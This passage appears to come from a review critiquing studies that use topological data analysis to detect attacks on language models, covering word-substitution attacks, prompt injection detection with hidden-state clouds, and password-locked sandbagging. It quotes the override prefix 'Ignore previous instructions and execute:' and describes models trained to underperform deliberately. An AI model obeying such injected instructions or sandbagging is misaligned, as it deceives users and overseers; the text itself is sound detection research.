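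The barcode exists even if the distances violate the triangle inequality, because building the Vietoris-Rips complex only requires comparing each distance with ε, and raising ε only adds simplices. The link between H0 bars and the minimum spanning tree also holds, because Kruskal's algorithm works with any edge lengths.

One form of stability also holds. If the clean and perturbed texts have the same tokens and no distance in the table changes by more than δ, the bottleneck distance is at most δ. The argument behind the point-cloud theorem still applies because it uses only the changes in distances.

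For example, if 0.1 of B's weight moves from C to A, the averages become 0.6 and 0.9, so the distances become 0.4 and 0.1. The H0 bars then end at 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0.05 and 0.45. Each endpoint moves by 0.05, which equals the largest change in the table.

This bound is about distances, which can change more than the attention weights do. Averaging and subtracting from 1 never enlarge a change, but rescaling can. If a head's weights run from 0 to 0.2, rescaling multiplies every difference between them by five.

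Without the triangle inequality, a small distance between a new point and an existing one no longer guarantees a small change in the barcode. In a metric space, adding a point 0.05 from an existing one can move the barcode by at most 0.1. If A and C are 1 apart, their barcode has a single finite H0 bar of length 1. Adding B, 0.05 from C and 0.45 from A, produces finite bars that end at 0.05 and 0.45. The optimal matching deletes all three finite bars, so the bottleneck distance is 0.5. This is five times the metric bound, even though the distance between A and C is unchanged. The missing guarantee matters in practice because a typo or a synonym can add a token, and a prefix always does.

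### Longer texts have different barcodes

A barcode has one H0 bar per token, so a longer text has more bars regardless of its content. In BERT, added text also takes attention away from the original tokens, because each row of the attention map still sums to 1.

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, every weight is 0.01 and every distance is 0.99. This example omits the rescaling step, which needs unequal weights. Adding a 25-token prefix lowers the weights to 0.008 and raises the distances to 0.992. The 99 original finite H0 bars lengthen only from 0.99 to 0.992, but the prefix adds 25 bars that have no partner. Each unpartnered bar is 0.496 from the diagonal, and this is the bottleneck distance. The largest possible value is 0.5, since no bar here can be longer than 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance is about 12.6, of which the unpartnered bars contribute 12.4. Any two prefixes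 of the same length would give the same distances here, even if one were a polite greeting and the other a malicious instruction.

The number of loops also depends on the length of the text. In the simplest method that Perez and Reinauer used, edges appear one at a time but triangles never fill the loops. A text of n tokens then always has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 H1 bars, one for each loop, so a text of 13 tokens has 66 and a text of 14 has 78. When triangles do fill the loops, the number is no longer fixed, but a longer text still has more pairs of tokens from which loops can form.

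Rescaling undoes some of the loss of weight. If a prefix lowers every original weight by a fifth and the smallest weight is 0, dividing by the largest weight restores the old values. This works only if none of the new weights exceeds the largest original one, and it does not remove the extra bars. In GPT-style models, text added at the beginning draws attention away from everything after it, but text added at the end leaves all earlier rows unchanged.

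A prefix study therefore needs a harmless prefix with the same number of tokens as a control, like the length-matched control that Tsuji and colleagues used for typos. Using the mean bar length instead of the total would reduce the problem, but weaker attention can still change the mean.

### The classifier that withstood half the attacks

Perez and Reinauer tested whether a classifier could work from attention barcodes alone. They fine-tuned BERT on each task, computed barcodes for its 144 heads, and turned these into persistence images. To do this, they plotted each bar as a dot, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other, then blurred the dots and summed their brightness in each cell of a grid. The simplest method gave two images per head, one for H0 and one for H1, or 288 per text. A convolutional network then classified the text from these images. It labeled film review excerpts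 as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for BERT.

They then used TextAttack, a collection of attack methods, to generate 100 attacks on BERT, of which 89 succeeded. One successful attack replaced "charming" with "cutie" and "affecting" with "afflicts", which changed BERT's classification of the review from positive to negative. The topological classifier gave the same answer before and after the attack in 46 of the 89 cases (52%). It classified 83 of the 89 reviews correctly before the attack, and 40 of those 83 (48%) correctly afterwards.

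All of these attacks targeted BERT rather than the topological classifier. BERT failed on all 89 texts because Perez and Reinauer had selected texts on which it failed. Any classifier that makes somewhat different mistakes would look more robust than BERT on these texts. A second BERT model, trained from a different random starting point, might also withstand many of the attacks, so testing one would show how much of the benefit comes from topology.

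Someone could attack the topological classifier directly. Many word-substitution attacks need only a classifier's outputs, and the simplest version of the topological classifier takes about twice as long as BERT to process a text, so the computing time would be manageable. There is no particular reason to expect the classifier to withstand half of the attacks designed against it.

Perez and Reinauer also found that the persistence images were not stable. Across the first ten attacks, the distance a single head's images moved could differ by a factor of 100, and the images changed even when the classifier's answer stayed the same. They concluded that the robustness must come from the classification step. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that one classifier is stable under borrowed attacks, but not that the topological measure is stable.

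Using fewer heads made no clear difference to robustness. The share of unchanged answers ranged from 44% to 58% as the number of heads varied from 1 to 144, with no consistent trend. There were only 89 attacks, so much of that spread could be chance.

It is also unclear how much topology contributes to the classifier's performance. In a separate task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, most of the highest-scoring heads put nearly all their attention on the marker that BERT adds at the end of a sentence. The resulting graph is roughly a star centred on the marker. Each finite H0 bar ends when a token joins the marker, so its length is one minus the weight between them. A single column of the attention map therefore gives almost the same numbers.

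### Word substitutions across layers

In *Using Topological Data Analysis to Characterize the Layers of Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of an attack varies from layer to layer. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three small models that read a whole text at once, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a model's answer and replaces them with near-synonyms until the answer changes. In each layer, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the topological features of the original and attacked reviews.

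The distances were largest in the late layers and smaller but still notable in the early ones. The pattern was similar in all three models, and several statistical tests supported it. The larger distances in late layers seem plausible because each layer works on the previous layer's output, so small differences can build up.

Measures that don't use topology show a similar pattern. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) measures the ordinary correlation between BERT's attention weights before and after words in the input are changed. Heads in later layers tended to be less robust, while heads within the same layer were about equally robust. The word changes are chosen to alter the explanation of a model's answer rather than the answer itself, so a large change in late attention may not mean that the answer has changed.

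As a simpler baseline, Tang and colleagues summed the absolute differences between the original and perturbed attention weights in each head. The topological distances separated the layers more clearly than this baseline did. But distinguishing attacked reviews from clean ones, or successful attacks from harmless rewording, would be a better test of whether the topological measure could warn users of a wrong answer.

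Differences between layers could also come from the scale of their barcodes. If bars are generally longer in late layers, the same percentage change produces a larger Wasserstein distance there. Input length is also still a problem, though a smaller one than with prefixes. When a two-token synonym replaces a one-token word, the new barcode has an extra H0 bar, which adds more to the distance in layers with longer bars. A useful control would replace the same number of words with synonyms that change neither the token count nor the model's answer.

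### Prefixes meant to cause bad answers

The same student team also worked on *The Shape of Vulnerability*. Harvey Mudd College's *Using Topology to Characterize and Interpret Large AI Models* (2026) lists the students who wrote the two studies as members of one project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

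In AI safety, "sandbagging" usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability. Tsai and colleagues use the word for prefixes meant to make a model perform badly. In one experiment they put these prefixes before Yelp reviews, and in another they put code-injection prefixes, such as "Ignore previous instructions and execute:", before programming problems. They studied six small models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DistilGPT2 and CodeBERT. RoBERTa and CodeBERT each have 125 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models have.

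Loops tended to be shorter-lived with the sandbagging prefixes in all four models for which the study compares H1 barcodes (three BERT-style models and DistilGPT2, a small GPT-style model). The H1 Betti curves, averaged over 20 samples per condition, peaked at a joining distance of about 0.011 with the prefix and about 0.013 without it. The peak was also higher with the prefix, so there were more loops at once. Tsai and colleagues call the change "topological compression", a term Fay and colleagues use for a different pattern.

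The clean prompts were the same texts without a prefix, and the study reports no control with a harmless prefix of equal length. The difference in loops could therefore come from the wording of the prefix, its length or both.

The scale of the results makes length an especially serious concern. Under the published formula, two tokens are within 0.012 of each other only if their average rescaled weight is at least 0.988. Each of the two weights must then be at least 97.6% of the largest value after rescaling. A loop needs at least four tokens, each with two links this strong. Ordinary reviews are unlikely to produce many such loops, so the calculation may have differed from the published formula.

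If the joining distances were instead on the scale of the raw attention weights, length alone could explain the shift. The average weight in an attention map is one divided by the number of tokens, or about 0.013 for 77 tokens and 0.011 for 91, so a 14-token prefix would be enough to cause the shift. This is only a guess, but repeating the experiment with harmless prefixes would test it.

The study also gives bottleneck distances between the H1 barcodes with and without a prefix:

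| Model | Sandbagging prefix | Code-injection prefix |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0035 | 0.0048 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0052 | 0.0061 |
| CodeBERT | Not reported | 0.0092 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.0021 | Not reported |

Tsai and colleagues take the large value for CodeBERT as a sign that models specialised in code are especially vulnerable to code injection, and the small value for DistilGPT2 as a sign that compressed models have less structure to disrupt. The small DistilGPT2 value may also come from averaging, which halves all the weights between tokens in a GPT-style model and so tends to shrink differences between barcodes. It is hard to tell whether any of these values is large without knowing how far apart the barcodes of two clean prompts usually are.

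The bottleneck distance can also depend on a single unusual loop. It is at most half the length of the longest bar in either barcode, because leaving every bar unmatched gives that distance. BERT's average of 0.0035 therefore requires some loops with a persistence of 0.007 or more. Many of the loops in the sandbagged texts appeared at about 0.008 to 0.012 and disappeared at about 0.012 to 0.016, so most of these had a persistence below 0.007.

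Tsai and colleagues also examine 816 pairs of features in RoBERTa, each matching a property of the text, such as its readability, with a property of the barcode. They compare the p-value of each pair's correlation with and without the prefix, and only 14 pairs differ by more than 0.1. They see this as a sparse but detectable effect of sandbagging. However, a p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two features were uncorrelated, so a change in it does not measure how much the correlation changed. The prefix also changes the text's readability and sentence lengths, which could alter the correlations even if it had no effect on the model's performance.

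The study did not measure whether the attacks worked. Its table of example outputs is labeled as illustrative rather than actual, and it reports no measurements of how the models behaved with and without the prefixes. For most of these models, it is unclear what a successful attack would be. Without further training, BERT and RoBERTa only predict missing words, and ELECTRA only detects whether a word in a text has been replaced. They do not answer requests, so a prefix with an instruction to answer badly cannot make their answers worse, although it can still change their attention maps.

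## Clouds of hidden states under adversarial inputs

An attention graph describes a single text and has a point for each token. A cloud of hidden states can instead have a point for each prompt, usually the last token's state, with a separate cloud for each layer and kind of input. Longer prompts then add no extra bars to the barcode, and the stability theorem for point clouds applies because the cloud uses ordinary distances. However, each barcode describes a collection of prompts rather than a single one.

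### An early attempt to predict attacks

Chauhan and Kaul (2022), in *BERTops*, used such clouds to estimate how easily attackers could fool a classifier, without running the attacks. They trained BERT on ten classification datasets, including news topics and film reviews. For each class, they collected last-layer hidden states of the marker that BERT adds at the start of a text, estimated how densely these states fill the space, and sampled a cloud from the estimate. They then scored each bar from birth b to death d as

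((d − b)/m)^p × ((d + b)/(2m))^q

where m is the latest death in the barcode. Long bars and late bars count most. The score for a dataset is an average over all bars, over the four ways of setting p and q to 2 or 3, and over the classes.

Across the ten datasets, the rank correlation between this score and the attack success rate ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 for the six attack methods Chauhan and Kaul used. A score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far points lie from the centre of their class relative to the class's spread, did better for two of the six methods. With ten datasets, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of this score's six correlations does.

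Chauhan and Kaul interpret a high score as a sign that the classes are spread out, with more points near the boundary between them. But dividing by m cancels the size of the cloud, so halving every distance would leave the score unchanged. The datasets also differ in subject, text length and number of classes, any of which could affect how well attacks work. Comparing many models trained on the same dataset would be a better test.

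### Clean and poisoned clouds

Those clouds all came from clean texts, but Fay and colleagues compare clouds from clean inputs with clouds from attacked ones. They use hidden states from TaskTracker, a collection that *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced for detecting injected instructions. The test set has 31,134 clean inputs and 31,134 poisoned ones, which have a second task hidden in the retrieved text. The models are Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 70B.

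Abdelnabi and colleagues put each input inside a template that ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The last token therefore always starts from the same embedding, so the distances between points come from what attention has carried over from earlier text. This makes the last token a more plausible summary of the model's instructions than an arbitrary final word. The template may not matter much, since in Mistral a linear detector worked about as well without it.

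For each layer they analysed, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random samples of clean inputs and 64 of poisoned inputs, with 4,096 inputs in each sample, and computed a barcode for each of the 128 clouds. Each barcode took about 37 seconds to compute on a high-end graphics processor. Of their 41 statistics, 35 are the mean, minimum, maximum, median, two quartiles and standard deviation of five quantities: H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, persistence and birth-to-death ratios of H1 bars. The other six are the total persistence, number of bars and entropy for H0 and for H1.

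Many of these statistics are correlated, so the researchers removed any whose correlation with one already kept was above 0.5. In Mistral this left between four and nine statistics, depending on the layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on 70% of the clouds and tested it on the other 30%. It labelled every test cloud correctly in every layer they analysed, in all six models.

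The mean H0 death stood out partly because it was the first in a large group of correlated statistics, so the pruning kept it to represent the group. Fay and colleagues warn that its prominence does not mean loops are unimportant.

Poisoned clouds typically had later H0 deaths and fewer loops, which lasted longer. The exceptions were these:

| Model | Later H0 deaths | Fewer loops | Longer-lived loops |
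|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Yes | Yes, but reversed in layer 32 | Yes |
| Mistral (7B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reversed in layer 32 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Yes | No consistent direction | Yes |

In Mistral's last layer, poisoned clouds had on average 166 fewer loops than clean ones, and their loops appeared 14.7 units later and lasted 0.32 units longer. In the first layer, the difference was only about four loops, and the loops in poisoned clouds appeared very slightly earlier. The results for Llama 3 70B, the largest model, cover only layers 1 to 32 of its 80. In a small check, injections designed to evade existing defences also produced fewer and later loops.

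### Perfect accuracy on groups of 4,096

Fay and colleagues compare the topological classifier's perfect score with the 87% to 99.5% accuracy of ordinary linear classifiers on the first layer's unreduced hidden states. But the linear classifiers labelled one input at a time, while the topological classifier labelled groups of 4,096 inputs from the same condition.

Grouping inputs can make poisoning much easier to detect. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in both conditions and averages 0.1 standard deviations higher for poisoned inputs. A cut-off halfway between the two averages labels 52% of single inputs correctly. The mean of 4,096 independent inputs from one condition has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. The gap between the conditions is then 6.4 standard deviations of the mean, and the same cut-off labels more than 99.9% of groups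 correctly.

The linear classifiers would also benefit from grouping. The weakest, a logistic regression, classified 87% of single inputs correctly. If its errors were independent and equally common in both conditions, a majority vote over 11 inputs would be right about 99.9% of the time. A fair comparison would give both methods groups of the same size.

Fay and colleagues also tested clouds of different sizes in one layer of Mistral. With larger clouds, the barcode statistics varied less within each condition and differed more between conditions, as expected if averaging over many inputs helps.

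From layer 8 onwards, a perfect score on groups adds little, because one of the linear classifiers already labelled every test input correctly. Abdelnabi and colleagues also set their detectors a harder task than the topological classifier faced, since it had seen the same kinds of attack in training as in testing. They trained linear classifiers on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. In layers 24 and 32 of Mistral, the AUC for single inputs was 0.999.

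Using the topological classifier as an alarm would also require batches that are entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but real traffic is usually mixed. If 1% of a batch is poisoned and the edges joining those prompts to the spanning tree are 10% longer than the rest, the mean H0 death rises by only about 0.1%.

Fay and colleagues, however, say they mainly want to use their classifier to learn how the shapes differ, and they do not present it as a detector. They acknowledge that linear methods can also separate the two conditions. The perfect score therefore shows only that the two collections have measurably different barcodes. Whether the barcodes explain anything about attacks depends on what causes the difference.

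### Overlapping clouds

The test clouds reused inputs from other clouds. Each condition has 64 clouds of 4,096 inputs, or 262,144 in total, drawn from a pool of 31,134, so each input appears in about eight clouds on average. Any two clouds from the same condition share about 539 inputs, or 13% of their points.

Fay and colleagues drew the clouds first and then split the barcode statistics into training and test sets, with about 45 clouds per condition in the training set. If the sampling was random, the chance that a given input appeared in none of those 45 clouds is (1 − 4,096/31,134)^45, or about 0.2%. A typical test cloud would therefore have only about seven inputs that were absent from every training cloud.

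This overlap probably does not explain the perfect score in later layers. In a separate test on Mistral, Fay and colleagues classified every cloud correctly in layers 16 and 32 with as few as 30 clouds of 100 inputs per condition. With 30 clouds, only about 7% of the inputs in a test cloud would also appear in a training cloud. The first layer needed at least 500 clouds.

Even if the two sets shared no inputs, both would come from the same collection, which reuses the same injected tasks at the beginning, middle and end of texts. The results therefore do not show how well the classifier would handle a new kind of attack. Setting aside one source of attacks, such as the coding tasks, before drawing any clouds would test this.

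The clean and poisoned inputs may also differ in ways other than the injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues state in an appendix that the clean texts came from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose entries usually have several paragraphs. They inserted 6,000 of the 6,250 injected tasks into passages from another dataset, SQuAD. A summary table in the paper lists both datasets for most of the injected tasks, so the exact mix is unclear. If the appendix is right, some of the difference between the clouds could come from the retrieved texts.

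### Spacing, scale and loops

The mean H0 death measures the spacing between neighbouring points, and almost any varied addition to the input could increase it. The average squared distance between two points drawn independently from a cloud with total variance V is 2V. If each input also receives a random insertion that adds an independent shift with variance W, the average squared distance becomes 2(V + W). When W is a quarter of V, typical distances grow by about 12%. The calculation would be the same whether the insertions were attacks or random harmless sentences.

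The poisoned inputs contain coding tasks, malicious questions and jailbreaks, so they would probably be more varied than the clean ones even if the model ignored every instruction. A suitable control would insert equally varied text that contains no instructions.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a similar control for their linear detector. They compared texts containing an injected question with texts in which the same question was a natural part of the passage, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" In Phi-3-mini, the AUC was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.58 in the eighth, but at least 0.99 in layers 16, 24 and 32. When the clean texts had no matching question, the AUC was at least 0.98 in every layer tested. Activations in the early layers therefore seem to reflect mainly the presence of an extra question, and those in the later layers that the question is an instruction.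 Fay and colleagues emphasise that their topological pattern appears early in the network, which is where this alternative explanation is most plausible.

Loops that appear later and last longer could also result from a change of scale alone. The number of loops is more informative because enlarging a cloud does not change it. Clean clouds also had higher persistent entropy in most cases, but entropy tends to rise with the number of bars, so this may largely be the same finding in another form.

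One could test whether the lower number of loops reflects more than ordinary spread by generating random clouds that match the real ones in variance along every direction, then counting their loops. If the random clouds had equally few loops, variance alone would explain the change.

Fay and colleagues computed one simpler statistic, the mean cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. They applied it to the change in each hidden state caused by reading the retrieved text. In most models, it was higher for poisoned inputs in deeper layers, so these inputs were more spread out by a measure that doesn't use homology. In Llama 3 70B, however, the mean cosine distance was lower for poisoned inputs in the middle layers, although their mean H0 death was higher.

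The average pairwise distance and the mean H0 death can disagree because the first averages over all pairs, while the second mostly reflects close neighbours. For points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the average distance is 7 and the mean H0 death is 3.67. For points at 0, 4, 8 and 12, the average distance falls to 6.67 while the mean H0 death rises to 4. The mean H0 death therefore contains information that the average distance lacks, but so does the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, which is 1 for every point in the first set and 4 for every point in the second. Nearest-neighbour distance would be a better baseline than average distance for testing whether the barcode adds anything.

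### Two meanings of "topological compression"

Fay and colleagues call their pattern "topological compression" because the structure becomes simpler, with fewer and larger loops, though the compressed clouds are more spread out.

Tsai and colleagues also use "topological compression", but for nearly the opposite pattern, in which attention graphs have more loops at once but the loops are shorter-lived. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the tokens within a text and the other concerns whole prompts. A prefix could easily tighten the loops within each text while making the texts more different from one another. But neither study confirms the other, and "attacks cause topological compression" is too ambiguous to summarize both.

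### Underperformance behind a password

Fay and colleagues also studied sandbagging in the usual sense. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 3,347 questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, keeping only questions that the original models could answer. They then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly when it did not. The model is "locked" without the password and "elicited" with it.

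The topological classifier again reached perfect accuracy, but the direction of the differences was inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, loops appeared later in the locked condition in all five layers analysed, much as they did for poisoned inputs. In Mistral's last layer, loops appeared 14.6 units earlier when the model was locked, whereas injected instructions had made them appear 14.7 units later in the same layer of the original model. Mistral's mean H0 death was also lower in the locked condition in four of the five layers.

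The number of loops was more consistent. It was lower in the locked condition in every layer of Llama 3 8B and in all but one layer of Mistral, where the two conditions were almost equal. This gives some support to "fewer loops" as a shared effect of both attacks, but not to the broader claim by Fay and colleagues that clouds become more dispersed under both.

The size of the clouds is also unclear. The hidden states came from a held-out portion of the questions, which must contain fewer than 3,347 questions. If each question had one prompt, the clouds must have had fewer than 4,096 points or contained duplicates. Each duplicate adds an H0 bar of length 0, which lowers the mean death. The password may also have caused the differences, because it is present in all of the elicited prompts and none of the locked ones. Giving the model a wrong password of the same length would show how much the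 extra text matters.

### Loops between neighbouring layers

Fay and colleagues also made barcodes for individual prompts. They took the last token's hidden state in two consecutive layers and plotted one point for each of its numbers, which they call neurons. The horizontal axis shows the neuron's value in the earlier layer, and the vertical axis shows its value in the later one. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so each prompt gives a two-dimensional cloud of 4,096 points. Most lie close to the diagonal, because a layer adds its output to the existing hidden state and usually changes each number only slightly. Loops can form where points lie farther from the diagonal.

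They computed the total persistence of these loops for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. In Mistral, it was higher for clean prompts in early layers and for poisoned prompts after about layer 12. They call this switch a phase transition. Llama 3 8B showed a similar switch at around layer 15 or later. Phi-3-mini showed no switch, and its total persistence was higher for clean prompts throughout.

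As a control, Fay and colleagues standardised the values and randomly shuffled the neurons so that the two coordinates of a point no longer belonged together. The difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared. They conclude that the effect depends on specific neuron-to-neuron pathways.

The control shows that the pairing matters, but a simple change in correlation could produce the same result. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the variance across the diagonal is 1 − r. Lowering r from 0.98 to 0.92 raises this variance from 0.02 to 0.08 and doubles the width of the cloud, which may lengthen its loops. Shuffling brings r close to 0 for both clean and poisoned prompts, which removes the difference between them. Comparing the loops with the correlation between layers would show whether the loops contain any further information.

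Fay and colleagues also suggest a way to find the most affected layers without knowing which prompts are poisoned. For each pair of layers, they computed the variance of total loop persistence over all 2,000 prompts. This variance had a rank correlation with the difference between clean and poisoned prompts of 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B.

Some of this correlation is built in, because a difference between two groups adds to the variance of the combined data. If a share p of the prompts is poisoned and the group averages differ by D, the added variance is p(1 − p)D². With D = 2 and equal groups, as in the experiment, the added variance is 1. If only 1% of the prompts are poisoned, it falls to about 0.04. The method may therefore work much worse when attacks are rare.

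### Executed, refused and ignored instructions

The spread of a poisoned cloud does not show whether the model followed the injected instructions. Fay and colleagues examined this with the local dispersion ratio. For each prompt, they took the change in the last token's hidden state caused by the retrieved text and found the 30 most similar changes among the other prompts. They then took the direction in which these neighbours vary most, and divided the total variance in all other directions by the variance in that one. If the variances are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is (2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. A low ratio means the neighbours lie almost along a line.

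In early layers, clean prompts had a higher ratio than prompts with injected instructions. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than for clean prompts when the model had executed or ignored the injected instructions, and lower when it had refused them. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity for instructions it executes or ignores and shuts down the processing of those it refuses.

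Refused prompts may also have a lower ratio because their subjects are more alike. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, and the collection mixes these with harmless coding tasks. Testing executed and refused versions of the same request would separate the two explanations. The size of the gap also calls for caution, because Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours after finding that this number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts.

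One of their controls also gave a puzzling result. Two random halves of the clean prompts had nearly equal ratios, as did two random halves of the poisoned prompts, but two random halves of a mixture of both differed systematically. Random halves of the same mixture should not differ systematically, so the result may point to a problem with how they divided or compared the samples. They see it instead as evidence that the measure captures a real difference between clean and poisoned prompts.

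The dispersion ratio was raised in the middle layers whether the model executed an injection or ignored it, although only an executed injection is a failure for the user. Abdelnabi and colleagues had found something similar with a learned measure of how far the retrieved text moved the hidden states. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model had executed, rejected or failed to notice the injected task, and the average distances were comparable in all three cases. GPT-4 judged only one response per prompt, so some of the apparently unnoticed injections might have succeeded on another attempt. Abdelnabi and colleagues regard the similar distances as an advantage for a security tool, which can raise an alarm before any harm is done. However, the similarity also makes such measures a poor guide to whether the model's answer is still correct.

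## Local measures for single tokens and single inputs

Some researchers examine the area around a single token's embedding, or how a model changes the distances between one input and similar ones. They do this because a barcode made from thousands of prompts can't be used to identify which prompt is likely to get a bad answer, or which word in it is responsible. These local measures don't use barcodes, so the stability theorem doesn't cover them.

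### Counting the neighbours of a token

A model's token embeddings form a point cloud that doesn't depend on the prompt. Many theories about language models assume that such clouds lie near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, but two crossing sheets of paper are not, because no neighbourhood of a point where they cross looks like a single flat sheet.

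Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* by counting neighbours. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2^d. On log-log axes, the count plotted against the radius is therefore a straight line whose slope is the dimension. This slope estimates the local intrinsic dimension from many neighbours, whereas the TwoNN estimator uses only the nearest two.

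On a gently curved manifold, the slope should stay the same as the ball grows. The fiber-bundle hypothesis is weaker because it also allows the slope to fall. A fiber bundle has a base with the same set of short-range directions, or fiber, attached at every point. In a long strip of paper 1 unit wide, for example, the base is the strip's length and the fiber is its width. A small ball around a point on the strip grows in both directions, so the slope is 2. Once the ball is wider than the strip, it can only take in more points along the length, and the slope falls to 1. Any significant change in slope counts against the manifold hypothesis, and a significant rise also counts against the fiber-bundle hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues looked for a rise at both smaller and larger radii.

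They illustrate the method with three GPT-2 tokens. For "#", the line is straight with a slope of about 53, so a radius 10% larger contains about 156 times as many tokens. For "¢", the slope changes at a radius of about 3.9. For "$", the slope changes at 3.8 and increases at 4.0. These tokens are only illustrations, since none of them reaches the 0.001 significance level that the researchers used for their results.

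The straight line for "#" does not show that its surroundings are smooth. If two lines of points cross at a token, the ball holds twice as many points as it would on one line, but the number still doubles when the radius doubles. A crossing is not a manifold, but its slope is 1 at every radius, as on a single line, so a failure to reject the hypothesis is uninformative.

A rejection also may not indicate a singularity, a point such as a crossing or a spike where no smooth description works. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so the test has to limit the curvature. Robinson and colleagues do this with the reach, the largest distance from a space within which every point has a single nearest point on the space (a sphere's reach is its radius). They estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller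 than their estimate, a rejection may reflect a sharp bend instead of a singularity.

Uneven spacing could have a similar effect. Suppose the points lie on a line, with 10 per unit of length within a distance of 1 from a token and 100 per unit beyond that. A ball of radius 1 around the token holds about 20 points, and a ball of radius 2 holds about 220. The slope between these radii is about 3.5, even though the space is one-dimensional. The theorem behind the test applies only at small radii, where the density changes little, and it is hard to know whether 3.6 to 4.0 is small enough in GPT-2.

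### The flagged tokens

Robinson and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 and three models with about 7 billion parameters. The last column below shows how many tokens the test would flag by chance at a significance level of 0.001 without a correction for vocabulary size.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radii | Expected by chance |
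|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The test flagged little more than one token in a thousand, close to the counts expected by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing but do not describe the correction. Nearly all the flags are probably real if the correction covers the whole vocabulary, but most could be false alarms if it covers only the several tests at each token.

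Some of the p-values would still be too small to dismiss as chance. The smallest in GPT-2 is about 3 in 100 million, while the smallest of 50,257 random p-values would typically be about 2 in 100,000. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tokens, would leave seven flagged tokens across the four models, with at least one in each. One flagged token is enough to reject the hypothesis that a model's whole vocabulary lies on a single gently curved manifold. But if only seven tokens are irregular, few prompts will contain one.

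The estimated dimension also varies widely within a model, which is further evidence against a single manifold. At smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimate of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. But estimates in the hundreds from about 50,000 points are rough at best. In Llemma 7B, the median and both quartiles are 4,096, which is just the number of coordinates in each embedding.

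Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings. For example, GPT-2's "affect" and Mistral's "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. They also note that GPT-2's flagged tokens tend to be ones that can only start a word; 45 of the 68 are labeled this way. Both patterns need a comparison with unflagged tokens, because many ordinary words have several meanings and many tokens can only start a word.

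Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical vocabularies but share no flagged tokens, apart from a few foreign characters that the lists do not identify. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training strongly affects the structure of the embeddings and that the two models should respond very differently to the same prompt. However, lists of 33 and 40 tokens flagged at random would share only 0.04 tokens on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence.

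*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts this result and assumes only that embeddings lie near a manifold within small neighbourhoods. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still takes as its central hypothesis that all of a model's token embeddings lie on one smooth, connected manifold.

### From a flagged token to an unstable answer

Robinson and colleagues write in their abstract that if two prompts have the same meaning and one contains a flagged token, the response to that prompt "will likely exhibit less stability than the other". This is their most important claim for users, but they did not measure it. Their test needs only the table of embeddings, and they ran it on a desktop processor in about 12 hours per model, without giving the models any prompts. They leave the effect on responses to future experiments. On their conference poster,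 they say more cautiously that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities".

The claim rests on a theorem about whether singularities survive the journey through a transformer. Let w be the length of the context window (the number of tokens the model can read at once), ℓ the number of coordinates in an embedding, and d the dimension of a manifold that contains all the embeddings. If one collects m tokens of output, with m no larger than w and

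m > 2wd/ℓ

then a typical transformer carries the shape of the space of token sequences into its output, singularities included.

For Mistral 7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the researchers take d to be 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 has a window of 1,024 tokens and 768-coordinate embeddings. With d = 389, the median estimate at smaller radii, it would need 1,038 tokens, more than its window holds. With d = 14, the median at larger radii, it would need only 38. So the conclusion for GPT-2 depends on which estimate is used. Using a median is also questionable, because half of the tokens have higher estimates and the manifold has to contain them all.

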